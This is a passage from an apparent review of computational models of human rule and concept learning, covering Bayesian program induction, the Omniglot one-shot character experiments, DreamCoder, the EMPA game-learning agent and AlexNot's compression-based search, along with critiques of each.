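In the tower and truck studies, the program was fixed and people only had to apply what they already knew. In *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans*, Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues (2024) studied how people learn a new rule. They wrote 250 rules that turn one list of numbers into another. An easy one repeats every number, so that 1, 3, 9, 7 becomes 1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7, and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. A hard one outputs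 the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, and about half the participants never found it.

Each participant had 11 trials on each of ten rules. On every trial they saw a list, typed the whole output they expected, and then saw the correct output. Over the 100 rules in the main analysis, they got 52 percent of answers right on average, and the averages for individual rules ranged from 4 to 87 percent. A random guess would succeed about once in 10<sup>30</sup> tries. Most of those who described their background had never programmed, and they did almost as well as those with serious programming experience.

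The analysis covers 392 of the 498 people who took part. Rule and colleagues excluded the rest for finishing too fast, getting fewer than ten answers right or repeating the same answer. Excluding low scorers could inflate the results, so they ran a replication through a different recruitment service. The same criteria excluded only one person in the replication, and accuracy was higher than in the original.

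Their learner, MPL, searches for a short program that explains the examples. Besides ordinary operations on lists, it has eight operations that revise programs. One stores the examples as a program, and another finds what several lines have in common and replaces the differences with variables. Two such steps can produce the hard rule above. With 500,000 search steps per trial, MPL matched human learning well. So did Fleet, an earlier learner that searches the same space of programs but lacks the revising operations. With 5,000 steps, Fleet did much worse, while MPL kept at least 84 percent of its learning rate.

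People took a median of 14.7 seconds to answer. If considering one hypothesis takes half a second to a second, even fairly slow responders have time for only 30 to 60. MPL was less accurate with 50 steps than with 5,000 but still learned at a rate within the human range. This is good evidence that people do not search blindly, but weaker evidence for MPL's particular operations, because Rule and colleagues chose most of the 100 rules to suit the kinds of reasoning those operations capture. MPL never solved 12 of the rules, including reversing a list and adding up its numbers, both of which people got right well over half the time. The 2026 model of Piriyakulkij and colleagues, which uses a language model to propose programs, covers all 250 rules.

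The order of the examples affects people's guesses, which would not happen in an ideal Bayesian calculation. This is another sign that people consider only a few hypotheses at a time. Thaker and colleagues tested the effect with number concepts in *Online learning of symbolic concepts* (2017). One group saw 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39, and another saw the same numbers with 31 moved to sixth place.

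The first group formed an early hypothesis like "numbers around 30" and kept it, although all four of the later numbers were multiples of three. The second group settled on multiples of three and then disregarded the 31, which contradicts that rule. Some participants also had to remember three unrelated numbers during the task, which strengthened the anchoring. Thaker and colleagues reproduced the effect in their model by cutting the number of hypotheses it kept from 130 to 70.

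Similar effects appear with other concepts. Participants in *Algorithms of Adaptation in Inductive Inference* (2022) guessed a hidden rule, saw more evidence and guessed again. Their second guesses kept odd details of the first. A model that makes small edits to its current hypothesis predicted these revisions better than an ideal Bayesian learner. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* (2024) found strong order effects in four experiments and attributed them to people storing parts of earlier solutions and building new concepts from them. Both accounts still treat concepts as being like programs, but neither describes people as learning them by ideal Bayesian inference.

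### Choosing tasks and models

Marcus and Davis (2013) argued in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* that researchers' choice of tasks and models had made the Bayesian case look stronger than it was.

The tower model can also be applied to a balance beam with weights on each side, because the physics is the same. For a wide range of set-ups and any reasonable amount of perceptual noise, the model predicts that people will always be right. But children and many adults often count the weights and ignore their distance from the middle. In another study, most participants thought that a rock released from a swinging string would fly off along a curve, when it actually leaves in a straight line.

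Marcus and Davis re-examined the model used in a study of everyday predictions by Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006). One question gave people the position of a friend's favourite line in a poem and asked how long the poem was. People's answers seemed to match the ideal calculation, which assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in the poem. Marcus and Davis found that favourites are usually first or last lines. When the calculation includes this fact, the ideal answers change and people's answers no longer match them.

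Their other main example was a word game by Frank and Goodman (2012), in which listeners guess which of three objects a speaker means. Suppose the speaker means a blue circle, and one of the other objects is blue but neither is a circle. "Circle" is then twice as specific as "blue". Frank and Goodman therefore assumed that speakers would say "circle" two-thirds of the time, and their model fitted almost perfectly. The model fits much worse if speakers are assumed to always use the most specific word, which is the standard rule in decision theory.

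Goodman, Frank and colleagues replied in *Relevant and Robust* (2015) that these points were useful but did not reveal a systematic problem with probabilistic models. The reply is convincing for some of the studies. Battaglia and colleagues mostly carried their settings over from one task to the next, which left little room for choosing a model after seeing the data. Baker and colleagues fitted each model to one part of the scenes and scored it on the rest. Psychologists also commonly assume that people choose the better option more often, but not always, and the food-truck model makes the same assumption.

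The early papers often failed to separate the claim that people's reasoning is probabilistic from the claim that it is optimal. *Descriptive vs. optimal bayesian modeling* (2015), a blog post, discusses a proposal by Tauber, Navarro, Perfors and Steyvers to drop the second claim and use Bayesian models only to describe what people believe. This answers the complaint about irrationality but strengthens the one about flexibility, because a good fit is easier to get when the prior can be chosen to match people's answers. Researchers then need an independent measure of what people expected beforehand.

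The balance-beam results are still hard to explain by simulation. Battaglia and colleagues had attributed the errors in early studies to explicit reasoning, rather than watching and acting on real objects, and noted that most participants in those studies were usually right. Perhaps people reason explicitly about a beam but simulate a tower. If so, proponents of the theory need to specify in advance which problems people will simulate, or they can explain away any failure.

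Davis later co-authored a more direct test, *Broken Physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley, Davis and Gureckis, 2020). It showed people short videos of physical scenes and asked how likely one event was, or how likely it was that this event and a second one would both happen. Suppose someone simulates a scene 100 times and a ball hits a block in 60 of the runs. The ball can then hit the block and knock it over in at most those 60 runs. Yet in three experiments, with 60, 180 and 100 participants, people on average rated the pair of events as more likely than the single event. If people ran a few new simulations for each question, the pair would sometimes seem more likely by chance, but not on average.

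Bass, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied with a model of partial simulation, in which people simulate only the objects that seem relevant to the question. When a question mentions a second event, people simulate more of the scene, which can make the first event look more likely. The model fitted people's errors closely. It keeps simulation but drops the idea that people consult one coherent model of the scene for every question. This may well be more realistic, since everyday judgment often has to be quick, but it is a more modest claim than the one Battaglia and colleagues made in 2013.

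### Centaur and what a good fit shows

Each model described so far covers one kind of task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) tried to predict people's choices across many kinds. They took the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open language model, and trained it further on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people it had not trained on better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's story or parts of its structure.

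Critics object that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested it outside its training data and found that it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the task instructions with ones that dictated a particular answer. Centaur often went on predicting what people had chosen under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on statistical patterns in the choices rather than on understanding the task. These results don't make Centaur's predictions on ordinary experiments less accurate, but they do show that it reaches some of them in a way that people do not.

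Even so, a network that predicts well can help to improve a theory, because it shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable and where a simpler model goes wrong. Binz and colleagues used Centaur to refine a readable model of how people choose between products. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* did something similar with the number game. The researchers took the network that imitates Tenenbaum's Bayesian model and trained it further on people's answers. The network then predicted those answers better than Tenenbaum's model did, and gave much more weight to rules such as "even numbers" and "numbers ending in 3". Although Tenenbaum's model had fitted well for years, people apparently favour such rules more than its prior allowed.

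For a long time, Bayesian models with a language of thought predicted how people learn logical rules far better than any rival, which seemed like good evidence that people have such a language. But these models had only been compared with the alternatives available at the time. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that language models fit the same kind of data at least as well, while making different predictions about which rules people have in mind. In another case, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* describes a transformer that learned invented instructions from a few examples. It gave systematic answers 82 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for people, and made some of the same kinds of error.

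The experiments establish that people's judgments depend on hidden properties such as mass, on obstacles that would change what happens, and on what another person can see. Models that leave these out usually do clearly worse. Any model of the mind, including a neural network, must therefore respond to the same facts in roughly the same way. For towers, trucks and carts, this strongly supports the first part of the case if "structured model" means a pattern of dependence among objects, forces, beliefs and goals, but the support is much weaker if the phrase means a program that the brain runs.

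Griffiths (2010) deliberately leaves for later the question of how the mind reaches its answers. To study it, researchers need other evidence, such as response times, the effects of distraction and order, and errors that one process would make and another would not. The anchoring results are evidence of this kind, and they count against a full Bayesian calculation but are consistent with many possible shortcuts. Such evidence is still missing for the food trucks. Baker and colleagues point out that their theory would apply equally well if an observer worked out the student's desires first and then reasoned back to his beliefs, without weighing every combination of the two.

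## Learning handwritten characters from one example

The models of towers, food trucks and number lists all start from a tidy description of the problem that the experimenters supplied. In 2015, Lake and colleagues published Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), a model that starts from pixels. It takes one image of an unfamiliar handwritten character and infers a small probabilistic program for drawing it. BPL then uses the program to recognise the character, redraw it or help invent new ones.

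The characters come from a data set called Omniglot. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) built it by asking online workers to copy 1,623 printed characters from 50 alphabets with a mouse or trackpad (*Supplementary Material for Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*). Some of the alphabets, such as Hebrew, Korean and Greek, are in everyday use, and others come from television shows and games. Omniglot has 20 drawings of each character, each stored as both a finished image and a recording of how the pen moved. BPL learned from 30 of the alphabets, called the background set, and Lake and colleagues tested it on characters from the other 20.

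The five tasks are recognising a new character from one example, working out the strokes that produced it, drawing new examples of it, inventing a character that suits a given alphabet, and inventing one without that constraint.

### How the program draws

BPL separates a type of character (the letter T), a particular drawing of it, and the image that results. If *ψ* is the program for the type, *θ* the drawing and *I* the image, then

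$$P(\psi, \theta, I) = P(\psi)\;P(\theta \mid \psi)\;P(I \mid \theta)$$

To produce a new character, the model makes a series of random choices:

1. It chooses how many strokes the character has, and how many sub-strokes each stroke has. A stroke lasts until the pen leaves the paper, and a sub-stroke ends when the pen briefly pauses.
2. For each sub-stroke, it picks a basic movement from a library of 1,250, then a precise curve and size. The choice depends on the previous movement, so common sequences such as right angles come up often.
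3. It decides where each stroke begins: at the start of an earlier stroke, at its end, somewhere along it, or in a separate place.
4. To make one particular drawing, it adds some noise to the curves, sizes and joins, like the unsteadiness of a hand, and slightly shifts and rescales the whole character.
5. It lays ink along the path, blurs it and flips a few pixels at random, which gives a black-and-white image 105 pixels square.

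A T could be two strokes, each a single straight movement, with the second starting about halfway along the first. The first three steps define the T, and each repetition of the last two gives a slightly different drawing of it.

The probabilities come from the background set. Lake and colleagues cut the pen recordings at each pause, which gave about 55,000 sub-strokes, and grouped similar ones to form the library. They then fitted about 1,600 programs to background images and counted how often each relation between strokes occurred. Half the strokes began along an earlier stroke, 34 percent in a separate place, 11 percent at the end of an earlier stroke and 5 percent at the start of one. They measured how much people's handwriting varies by refitting these programs to other drawings of the same characters.

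### From the image back to the program

At test time, BPL has to infer the strokes from an image alone. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, so a hand-coded procedure narrows the search. It thins the ink to lines one pixel wide and sends a simulated pen on random walks along them. At a junction, the pen is more likely to continue in roughly the same direction. It is as likely to lift as to make a 45-degree turn, and as likely to go back over a line as to make a 90-degree turn. The walks yield up to 150 candidates. BPL scores them, keeps the best few and adjusts their details to fit the image.

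To decide whether a test image shows the same character as a known one, BPL keeps the programs it inferred from the known image and changes only what can vary from drawing to drawing. In slightly simplified form, the score is

$$\log P(I_{\text{test}} \mid I_{\text{known}}) \approx \log \sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k \, \max_{\theta}\; P(I_{\text{test}} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta \mid \psi_k)$$

where *w<sub>k</sub>* is the weight of the *k*-th best program. The first factor after the maximum is high if the adjusted drawing reproduces the test image. The second is low if this took more stretching than handwriting normally shows. In one published example, the correct match scored −646 and two wrong ones scored −1,276 and −1,794. BPL also does the comparison in reverse, fitting the test image's programs to the known image, which makes up for some of the programs that its search misses.

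### Recognition

In the recognition test, a person or model sees one new character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Random guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time. Forty people answered ten questions each and got 4.5 percent wrong, or 18 of 400. BPL got 3.3 percent wrong, or about 13 of 400, and the difference is too small to rank one above the other. The error rate was 8.0 percent for the best neural network, 13.5 percent for a more standard image network, and 34.8 percent for a network designed to learn from few examples.

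Lake and colleagues then removed parts of the model. When it had to draw every character as a single continuous curve, its error rate rose to 14.0 percent. When they tripled the variation it expected between drawings of the same character, the rate rose to 11.0 percent. But when they removed its learned preferences for particular movements, sizes, positions and relations, the rate was still only 3.5 percent. So recognition depends on dividing characters into parts and on knowing how much handwriting varies, and hardly at all on these learned preferences.

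For example, people draw a plus sign as two straight lines that cross, but two right-angled strokes that touch at their corners would leave much the same ink. Without its learned preferences, BPL gives both versions the same prior probability. In many such cases, however, the natural version also fits the pixels better, so BPL can identify it from the image alone.

### Can judges spot the computer?

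For the other tasks, Lake and colleagues used what they called visual Turing tests. In the first, a judge saw a character and two sets of nine new drawings of it, one by nine people and one by BPL, and had to say which set came from the computer. Judges who can't tell the sets apart should be right about half the time. For each task, the table also gives the result for a version of BPL with one part removed, which was tested with a separate group of judges.

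| What BPL produced | Judges | Correct on average | Judges reliably better than guessing | Correct with a weakened BPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of a character | 48 | 52% | 3 | 80% (too much variation between drawings) |
| Films of a character taking shape | 30 | 59% | 6 | 71% (random stroke order and direction) |
| New characters for a given alphabet | 35 | 49% | 8 | 69% (no learned stroke preferences) |
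| New characters with no alphabet given | 25 | 51% | 2 | 68% (one continuous curve) |

The judges' results with the weakened versions show that they could do these tasks when there was a difference to notice. With the full BPL, they did about as well as guessing on three of the tasks and somewhat better with the films.

The 49 percent in the third row is less impressive than it looks. Besides the eight judges who were reliably right, ten were reliably wrong, so about half of the judges could tell the two sets apart but disagreed about which one was the computer's. The test also did not measure whether the new characters suited their alphabets. When Lake and colleagues paired BPL's characters with the wrong alphabets, another group of judges also scored 49 percent.

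Some of the conditions made the computer harder to spot. People had only three seconds to draw each invented character, because elaborate designs would have revealed a human author. For the first test, the researchers manually set the sizes of BPL's drawings to match people's. These are sensible ways to keep judges from relying on superficial clues, but they mean the tests compare BPL with people making quick, simple drawings.

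### What the builders supplied

BPL learned probabilities for strokes, sub-strokes and the four relations, but its designers chose those categories and wrote the model of ink and the rules for the imaginary pen. BPL chooses the shapes of its strokes largely independently, so the characters it invented could have strokes that overlapped unnaturally. The designers added a correction for this in the two tasks that required inventing characters. They also changed the weights to get more variety when BPL redrew a character, because it would otherwise have used its single best program nearly every time. Lake and colleagues acknowledged that the causal structure was "prewired".

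BPL also had the advantage of learning from pen recordings, which show how each character was drawn, while the rival networks learned from images alone. This matters most for the films, because BPL had learned the order and direction of strokes from people. It matters less for recognition, where BPL did almost as well without its stroke library. The built-in assumption that characters consist of strokes helped more in that task.

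### Three years later

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed other researchers' work with the data. Many had worked on recognition, but often in an easier form. In one popular version, the characters to choose from came from different alphabets, so they looked less alike. A prototypical network, which learns to place drawings of the same character close together, had an error rate of 4.0 percent on that version and 13.7 percent on the original. Researchers had also quadrupled the number of training characters by treating rotated copies as new characters.

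The table gives error rates on the original kind of question, with choices from a single alphabet.

| Model | 30 background alphabets | 5 background alphabets | 30 alphabets plus altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% | – |
| Standard image network | 13.5% | 23.2% | – |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% | 6.0% |
| Recursive cortical network | 7.3% | – | – |
| Attentive recurrent comparator | – | – | 1.5% |

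The last model, which compares two images through a series of glances, was more accurate than BPL, so by 2019 a network could do the task if it had enough varied training. The best evidence for BPL is in the middle column, where the models trained on only five alphabets, since few people know 30. BPL made hardly more errors with five alphabets than with 30, while the prototypical network's errors more than doubled. Lake and colleagues called BPL's strong assumptions "controversial but so far necessary" for learning from so little.

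Lake and colleagues found less progress on the other four tasks. Networks could draw new examples of a character, but the strokes were often indistinct, and the drawings varied either too much or too little. They doubted that these drawings would pass a visual Turing test, although nobody had run one. They thought networks could soon invent characters freely. No new model had attempted all five tasks.

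### Letting networks choose the strokes

The closest successor to BPL came from Lake's group. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) describes a program that still draws a character stroke by stroke and lays down the ink by explicit rules, but uses neural networks to determine from the canvas so far where the next stroke starts, what shape it takes and whether to stop. This removes BPL's assumption that strokes are largely independent, which had made the characters BPL invented from scratch too simple. It also replaces BPL's four hand-written relations with patterns that the networks learn.

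The hybrid handled four of the five tasks and made 5.7 percent errors in recognition, so it was a little less accurate but needed less design by hand. Its invented characters look more like real ones, but lines that should meet sometimes don't. Feinman and Lake left visual Turing tests for later. Their model also learned from pen recordings. *Generating new concepts with hybrid neuro-symbolic models* (2020) compared three networks and found that the one with the most explicit division into parts generalised best. That supports building in parts, at least with a training set of this size.

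Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, describe a method that works without background alphabets, pen recordings or strokes. It covers the ink of a single character with a few oval clouds of points, which act as rough parts. It recognises other drawings by how much their clouds overlap with that character's, and creates new characters with a small network trained on clouds from the given ones. Its recognition was good but not among the best, though judges largely could not tell the characters it created from people's. This weakens the visual Turing tests as evidence for programs, because a method with no model of how a pen moves can also produce characters that look as if a person drew them.

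### Diffusion models and one-shot drawing

Another weakness of visual Turing tests is that a model could pass by copying the example almost exactly. In *Diversity vs. Recognizability*, Boutin, Singhal and colleagues (2022) therefore measured how much a model's drawings of a character differ from one another and how often a separate network still recognises them. On Omniglot, some neural networks came close to people on both measures.

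Diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, came closer still. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided here by the one example, and have no explicit strokes or relations. Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) found in *Diffusion Models as Artists* that these models matched human drawings better than earlier kinds of network, on Omniglot and on a set of quick sketches of everyday things. A gap remained for the more original sketches. At one fairly high level of originality, the separate network recognised 96 percent of people's sketches, 92 percent of those from the best diffusion model and 87 percent of those from a simpler one. People also seemed to rely on fewer details than the model did. For a cat's head, they picked out the ears, while the model gave weight to the whole outline.

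A year later, Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Latent Representation Matters* that the gap was "almost closed". Their diffusion models work on a compressed version of each image, and the most human-like results came from training that keeps drawings of one concept close to a typical example. The main results are for the sketches, but Omniglot showed similar trends.

These results count against the 2019 report's prediction that the remaining tasks would require explicit parts and causes. But the diffusion models were tested under easier conditions than BPL. For Omniglot, they trained on most characters of every alphabet, so the test included no new alphabets. For the sketches, they trained on 275,000 drawings, 500 for each of 550 concepts. Networks also scored the results, and their scores may differ from human judgments.

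The most recent work on pen strokes also relies more on data than on design. In *PenGPT*, Greydanus (2026) trained a small transformer, with 5 million weights, to predict pen movements one after another, much as a language model predicts text. It writes realistic cursive and print and can imitate the style of a writer it has not seen. Most of the improvement came from more data and better training. PenGPT keeps one of BPL's advantages, the record of how the pen moved, but does not need a hand-designed account of how strokes combine. However, imitating a writer's style is a different task from learning a new character, so the two models' results can't be compared directly.

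BPL has therefore lost its lead in recognition where training data are plentiful, and most of its lead in drawing new examples. Its results with five alphabets have held up better, since Feinman and Lake trained on 30 and the diffusion models on more. BPL is also still unusual as a single model that does all five tasks. Zou and Kurtz left out the task of finding the strokes, which they considered less central, and a diffusion model that produces only pixels does not identify strokes.

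### From characters to common sense

Handwriting suits this approach unusually well. Every character results from a few pen movements, so the designers knew the true cause of each image and could record it. Feinman and Lake recommend building in causal knowledge where people have it, as with handwriting, and using more generic networks where the process is less clear. The process is less clear for much of common sense, since no data set records what everyone in a quarrel believes and wants the way Omniglot records the path of a pen.

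Even recognising an animal is a different problem from recognising a character, because it is hard to say what would correspond to strokes in a species. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) presents a test in which a learner sees one member of an unfamiliar species and a few examples of related species, and must then identify other members in new poses and from new angles. *Towards a universal language of concepts* (2026), a survey of concept-learning research, describes a trade-off in which concentrating on one class of concepts makes the search manageable but the resulting language less general.

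BPL also captures only part of what people notice in characters. It doesn't explicitly represent symmetry, parallel lines, or the fact that the bar across a 7 is optional. Abstraction is supposed to find general patterns like these. BPL can reuse a stroke in a new character, but it cannot learn from a few symmetrical letters that an alphabet's letters tend to be symmetrical and apply that to letters with different strokes.

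BPL supports the case for probabilistic program induction by showing that one example can be enough for a learner that already has the right building blocks. It provides much less evidence about where a learner would get the building blocks for understanding physics or other people's minds. Lake and colleagues proposed extending the approach to tools, furniture, gestures and spoken words, and had already built a prototype that learned words from parts, though without a causal model of speech. They also suggested that a deeper form of learning to learn might construct the causal structure that they had built into BPL by hand.

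## Systems that search for programs without a language model

BPL could learn a character from one drawing because its designers had already supplied strokes, joins and ink. To extend program induction to other subjects, people must either write such building blocks for each subject or build a system that learns them. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020) tried the second approach in *DreamCoder*. The system starts with some basic operations and a collection of problems, usually 100 to 200, and builds its own domain-specific language as it solves them.

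### DreamCoder's three phases

DreamCoder works in cycles of three phases, loosely inspired by waking and sleeping. In the wake phase, it searches for a program *ρ* that solves each problem *x*, and prefers programs with a high value of

$$P(x \mid \rho)\;P(\rho \mid L)$$

Here *L* is the library, the set of operations DreamCoder has at that point. The first factor is the likelihood, which for most problems is 1 if the program reproduces all the examples and 0 if it doesn't. The second factor is the prior, which is higher for programs that are short when written with the library.

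In the abstraction phase, DreamCoder looks for patterns that its successful programs share and adds them to the library as new functions. Suppose it has solved two problems about lists of numbers, using little more than the ability to repeat a step:

```
double each number:      if the list is empty, stop
                         otherwise double the first number, then repeat on the rest
subtract one from each:  if the list is empty, stop
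                         otherwise subtract one from the first number, then repeat on the rest
```

The programs differ only in what they do to each number. DreamCoder can store the common part as a function, which programmers call `map`:

```
map(f, list):            if the list is empty, stop
                         otherwise apply f to the first number, then repeat on the rest
double each number:      map(double, list)
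subtract one from each:  map(subtract one, list)
```

To see when this is worthwhile, suppose the common part takes six primitives and each original program takes eight. The two programs then take 16 in total. With `map` the total is 12: six for the function and three for each shortened program. If only one program used the pattern, storing it would raise the total from eight to nine. DreamCoder makes this trade-off by looking for the library that maximises

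$$P(L)\prod_{x}\;\max_{\rho'}\;P(x \mid \rho')\;P(\rho' \mid L)$$

where *ρ′* ranges over equivalent ways of writing the program it found for *x*, and *P(L)* is lower for larger libraries.

Adding `map` helps with later problems. A program that would have taken ten primitives, including the six that `map` replaces, now takes five. With `map` added to 20 primitives, there are about four million candidate programs of that length. A computer that checks a million programs a second can check them all in four seconds, compared with four months for the programs of ten primitives.

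The common part is often hidden because two programs can do similar things in different ways. In Ellis and colleagues' version of this example, there are about 10<sup>14</sup> equivalent ways of writing the programs. DreamCoder can compare them in minutes because it stores each shared piece only once.

A larger library also has a drawback, because the search has more operations to choose from at each step. To compensate, the dreaming phase trains a neural network to predict which operations a new problem will need. A hundred or so problems are too few to train the network, so DreamCoder invents more. It assembles random programs from its library, runs them to create problems, and solves those problems by search. The network learns to predict the solutions. Half its training comes from invented problems and half from real ones that DreamCoder has already solved. In the next wake phase, the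 search starts with the programs to which the network assigns the highest probability.

### From sorting lists to physical laws

When DreamCoder worked on list problems, it first learned `filter`, which keeps the items that pass a test. It used `filter` to build a function that finds the largest number in a list, and used that to build one that finds the *n*th-largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program uses five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program written with the starting operations alone uses 32 calls, and a brute-force search would take more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it.

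Ellis and colleagues tried DreamCoder on eight kinds of problem. The table shows six of them.

| Problems | Starting operations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming lists of numbers | General list operations, including `map` | About 20 new functions, such as `filter` and *n*th largest |
| Editing text | General list operations, including `map` | 79.6% of test problems solved, up from 3.7% before learning |
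| Drawing pictures | Pen movements, repetition, arithmetic on angles and distances | Nearly all test pictures drawn, with functions for polygons, spirals and symmetry |
| Building block towers | A simulated hand, repetition | Nearly all test towers built, with functions for arches and staircases |
| Finding 60 physical laws and identities from numerical data | Arithmetic and general list operations | 93% found, with functions for vectors and inverse-square laws |
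| Solving 20 introductory programming exercises | Recursion and a few operations from 1959 | All 20 solved, with `map` and similar functions rediscovered |

The text-editing result is impressive because DreamCoder learned a single set of operations for all the problems, whereas the 2017 competition they came from supplied a different hand-made set for each one. With the computing time the competition allowed, DreamCoder solved 84.3 percent of the problems, compared with 82.4 percent for the best entrant.

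DreamCoder solved fewer test problems when Ellis and colleagues removed either its network or its growing library. On problems that involved drawing pictures or building towers, none of the weakened versions or rival methods solved more than 60 percent.

Most of these programs are deterministic, but DreamCoder can also learn probabilistic ones. From examples such as $5.70, $2.80 and $7.60, it inferred a pattern that generated $2.40 and $3.30, although it had no information about money.

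DreamCoder shows that a system can learn useful building blocks, including some that its designers would otherwise have written. However, it can only compress programs it has already found, so some of the training problems must be easy enough to solve with the starting operations, and the harder problems must share structure with the easy ones. These conditions are difficult to meet with ARC, Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles, because every puzzle has a different rule. *Neural-Guided, Bidirectional Program Search for Abstraction and Reasoning* applied DreamCoder to ARC and found that the learned functions helped with harder puzzles, but described the progress as incremental.

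### Learning the rules of a video game

DreamCoder is given its examples, but someone playing an unfamiliar game has to act to find out how it works. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called EMPA that learns this way. It infers a game's rules as a program, chooses actions that test them, and runs the program forward to plan its moves.

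EMPA writes the rules in part of an existing language for simple Atari-style games, the Video Game Description Language. A description of a game specifies:

- how each kind of object moves, for example at random, in a straight line like a missile, or towards something it is chasing;
- what happens when two kinds of object touch, using 14 types of interaction such as destroying, teleporting and collecting, some of which can depend on what the player is carrying;
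- how the player wins or loses, which always happens when the number of some kind of object reaches zero.

With ten kinds of object, this language allows more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> different games. EMPA can learn the parts of a game separately, so it doesn't need to check every game. It learns how objects move by watching them. Ten kinds of object make only 45 pairs of different kinds, and EMPA assumes that a given pair always interacts in the same way under the same conditions, so one collision is almost enough to identify the rule. Rules that fully account for the collision get a likelihood of 1 − *ε*, and all others get a small likelihood, *ε*. If *ε* is 0.01, a single collision shifts the odds by a factor of 99 toward the rules that account for it.

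EMPA therefore plans its moves to produce collisions that it has not yet seen. In the game Bait, the player has to push boxes into holes to reach a key, then use the key to open the exit. Falling into a hole is fatal, and EMPA avoids holes once it has discovered this. After it picks up the key, it has reason to touch everything again, including the exit, because the effects may have changed.

EMPA plans by using the most probable program to simulate where different actions would lead. It gives credit for partial progress, such as having one fewer diamond left to collect, and for getting closer to the next target. It skips simulated situations that contain nothing new.

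Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so that pictures of keys or monsters would not give away the rules. The measure of learning efficiency was

$$\frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

EMPA did better than people on about two-thirds of the games. On 79 of the 90, its efficiency was between a tenth and ten times theirs. Double DQN, a deep reinforcement learning system that improves on the network that struggled with Frostbite, was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67 games and less than a ten-thousandth as efficient on 22. In Bait, EMPA completed all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps for the first two levels and had not completed the others after a million.

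EMPA also played somewhat like people. Both usually took short, direct paths to particular objects and touched deadly ones only a few times, whereas Double DQN often touched them hundreds or thousands of times. But EMPA sometimes kept looking for new ways to win after finding one, while people tended to stick with what worked.

These results are strong evidence that the right prior knowledge can make learning very fast, but they don't show that programs learn faster than neural networks in general. Double DQN started with no knowledge and received only pixels, while EMPA received a list of the objects, their positions and their collisions, along with information about which object it controlled and which objects were walls. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that Double DQN is not a serious rival account of human learning, and use it to estimate how much human-like knowledge helps.

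Some of that knowledge was about how to explore and plan. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's exploration with partly random actions, or removed its planning aids, it failed about as many games as Double DQN. EMPA still inferred rules in the same language, but it often couldn't reach the situations that would have revealed them, or couldn't find a winning sequence of moves.

The language also fitted the games exceptionally well, because the games ran on descriptions written in it. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work where the fit is less close. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a later system that uses a similar loop on games that come without a list of objects. However, that system relies on language models to identify the objects and write the rules.

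### AlexNot and compression

DreamCoder uses a neural network to guide its search. Case and Danger built AlexNot to find out how much is possible without one, and describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot solves ARC puzzles by evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes altered copies of candidate programs and keeps those that score well. Hand-written pattern-matchers for core knowledge, such as ideas of movement and number, guide the search.

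AlexNot looks for the programs that best compress the examples. A program compresses an example well if the program and a list of corrections to its output are together shorter than the example itself. The score therefore combines two costs:

$$\text{total length} = \text{length of program} + \text{length of corrections}$$

To illustrate such a score with invented numbers, suppose the output is a grid of 100 squares, each in one of ten colours. Listing every square's colour takes about 332 bits. Correcting one square takes about ten bits, seven to identify the square and three to give its colour. A 40-bit program that gets three squares wrong therefore has a total length of 70 bits. A 60-bit program that gets every square right has a total of 60 bits, so it is the better explanation even though the program itself is longer.

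This is Bayes' rule in another form. If each extra bit of program halves the prior and each extra bit of corrections halves the likelihood, then each extra bit in the total halves the posterior. So the 60-bit program is 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 1,000, times as probable as the one with errors. Suppose a third program takes 61 bits and also reproduces the examples perfectly, but gives a different answer to the test puzzle. It is half as probable as the 60-bit program, so the two answers have probabilities of about 1/3 and 2/3 respectively.

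AlexNot produces a distribution of this kind instead of a single best answer. The distribution can only be approximate because it leaves out programs the search hasn't found, but it can still show when the examples leave the rule uncertain.

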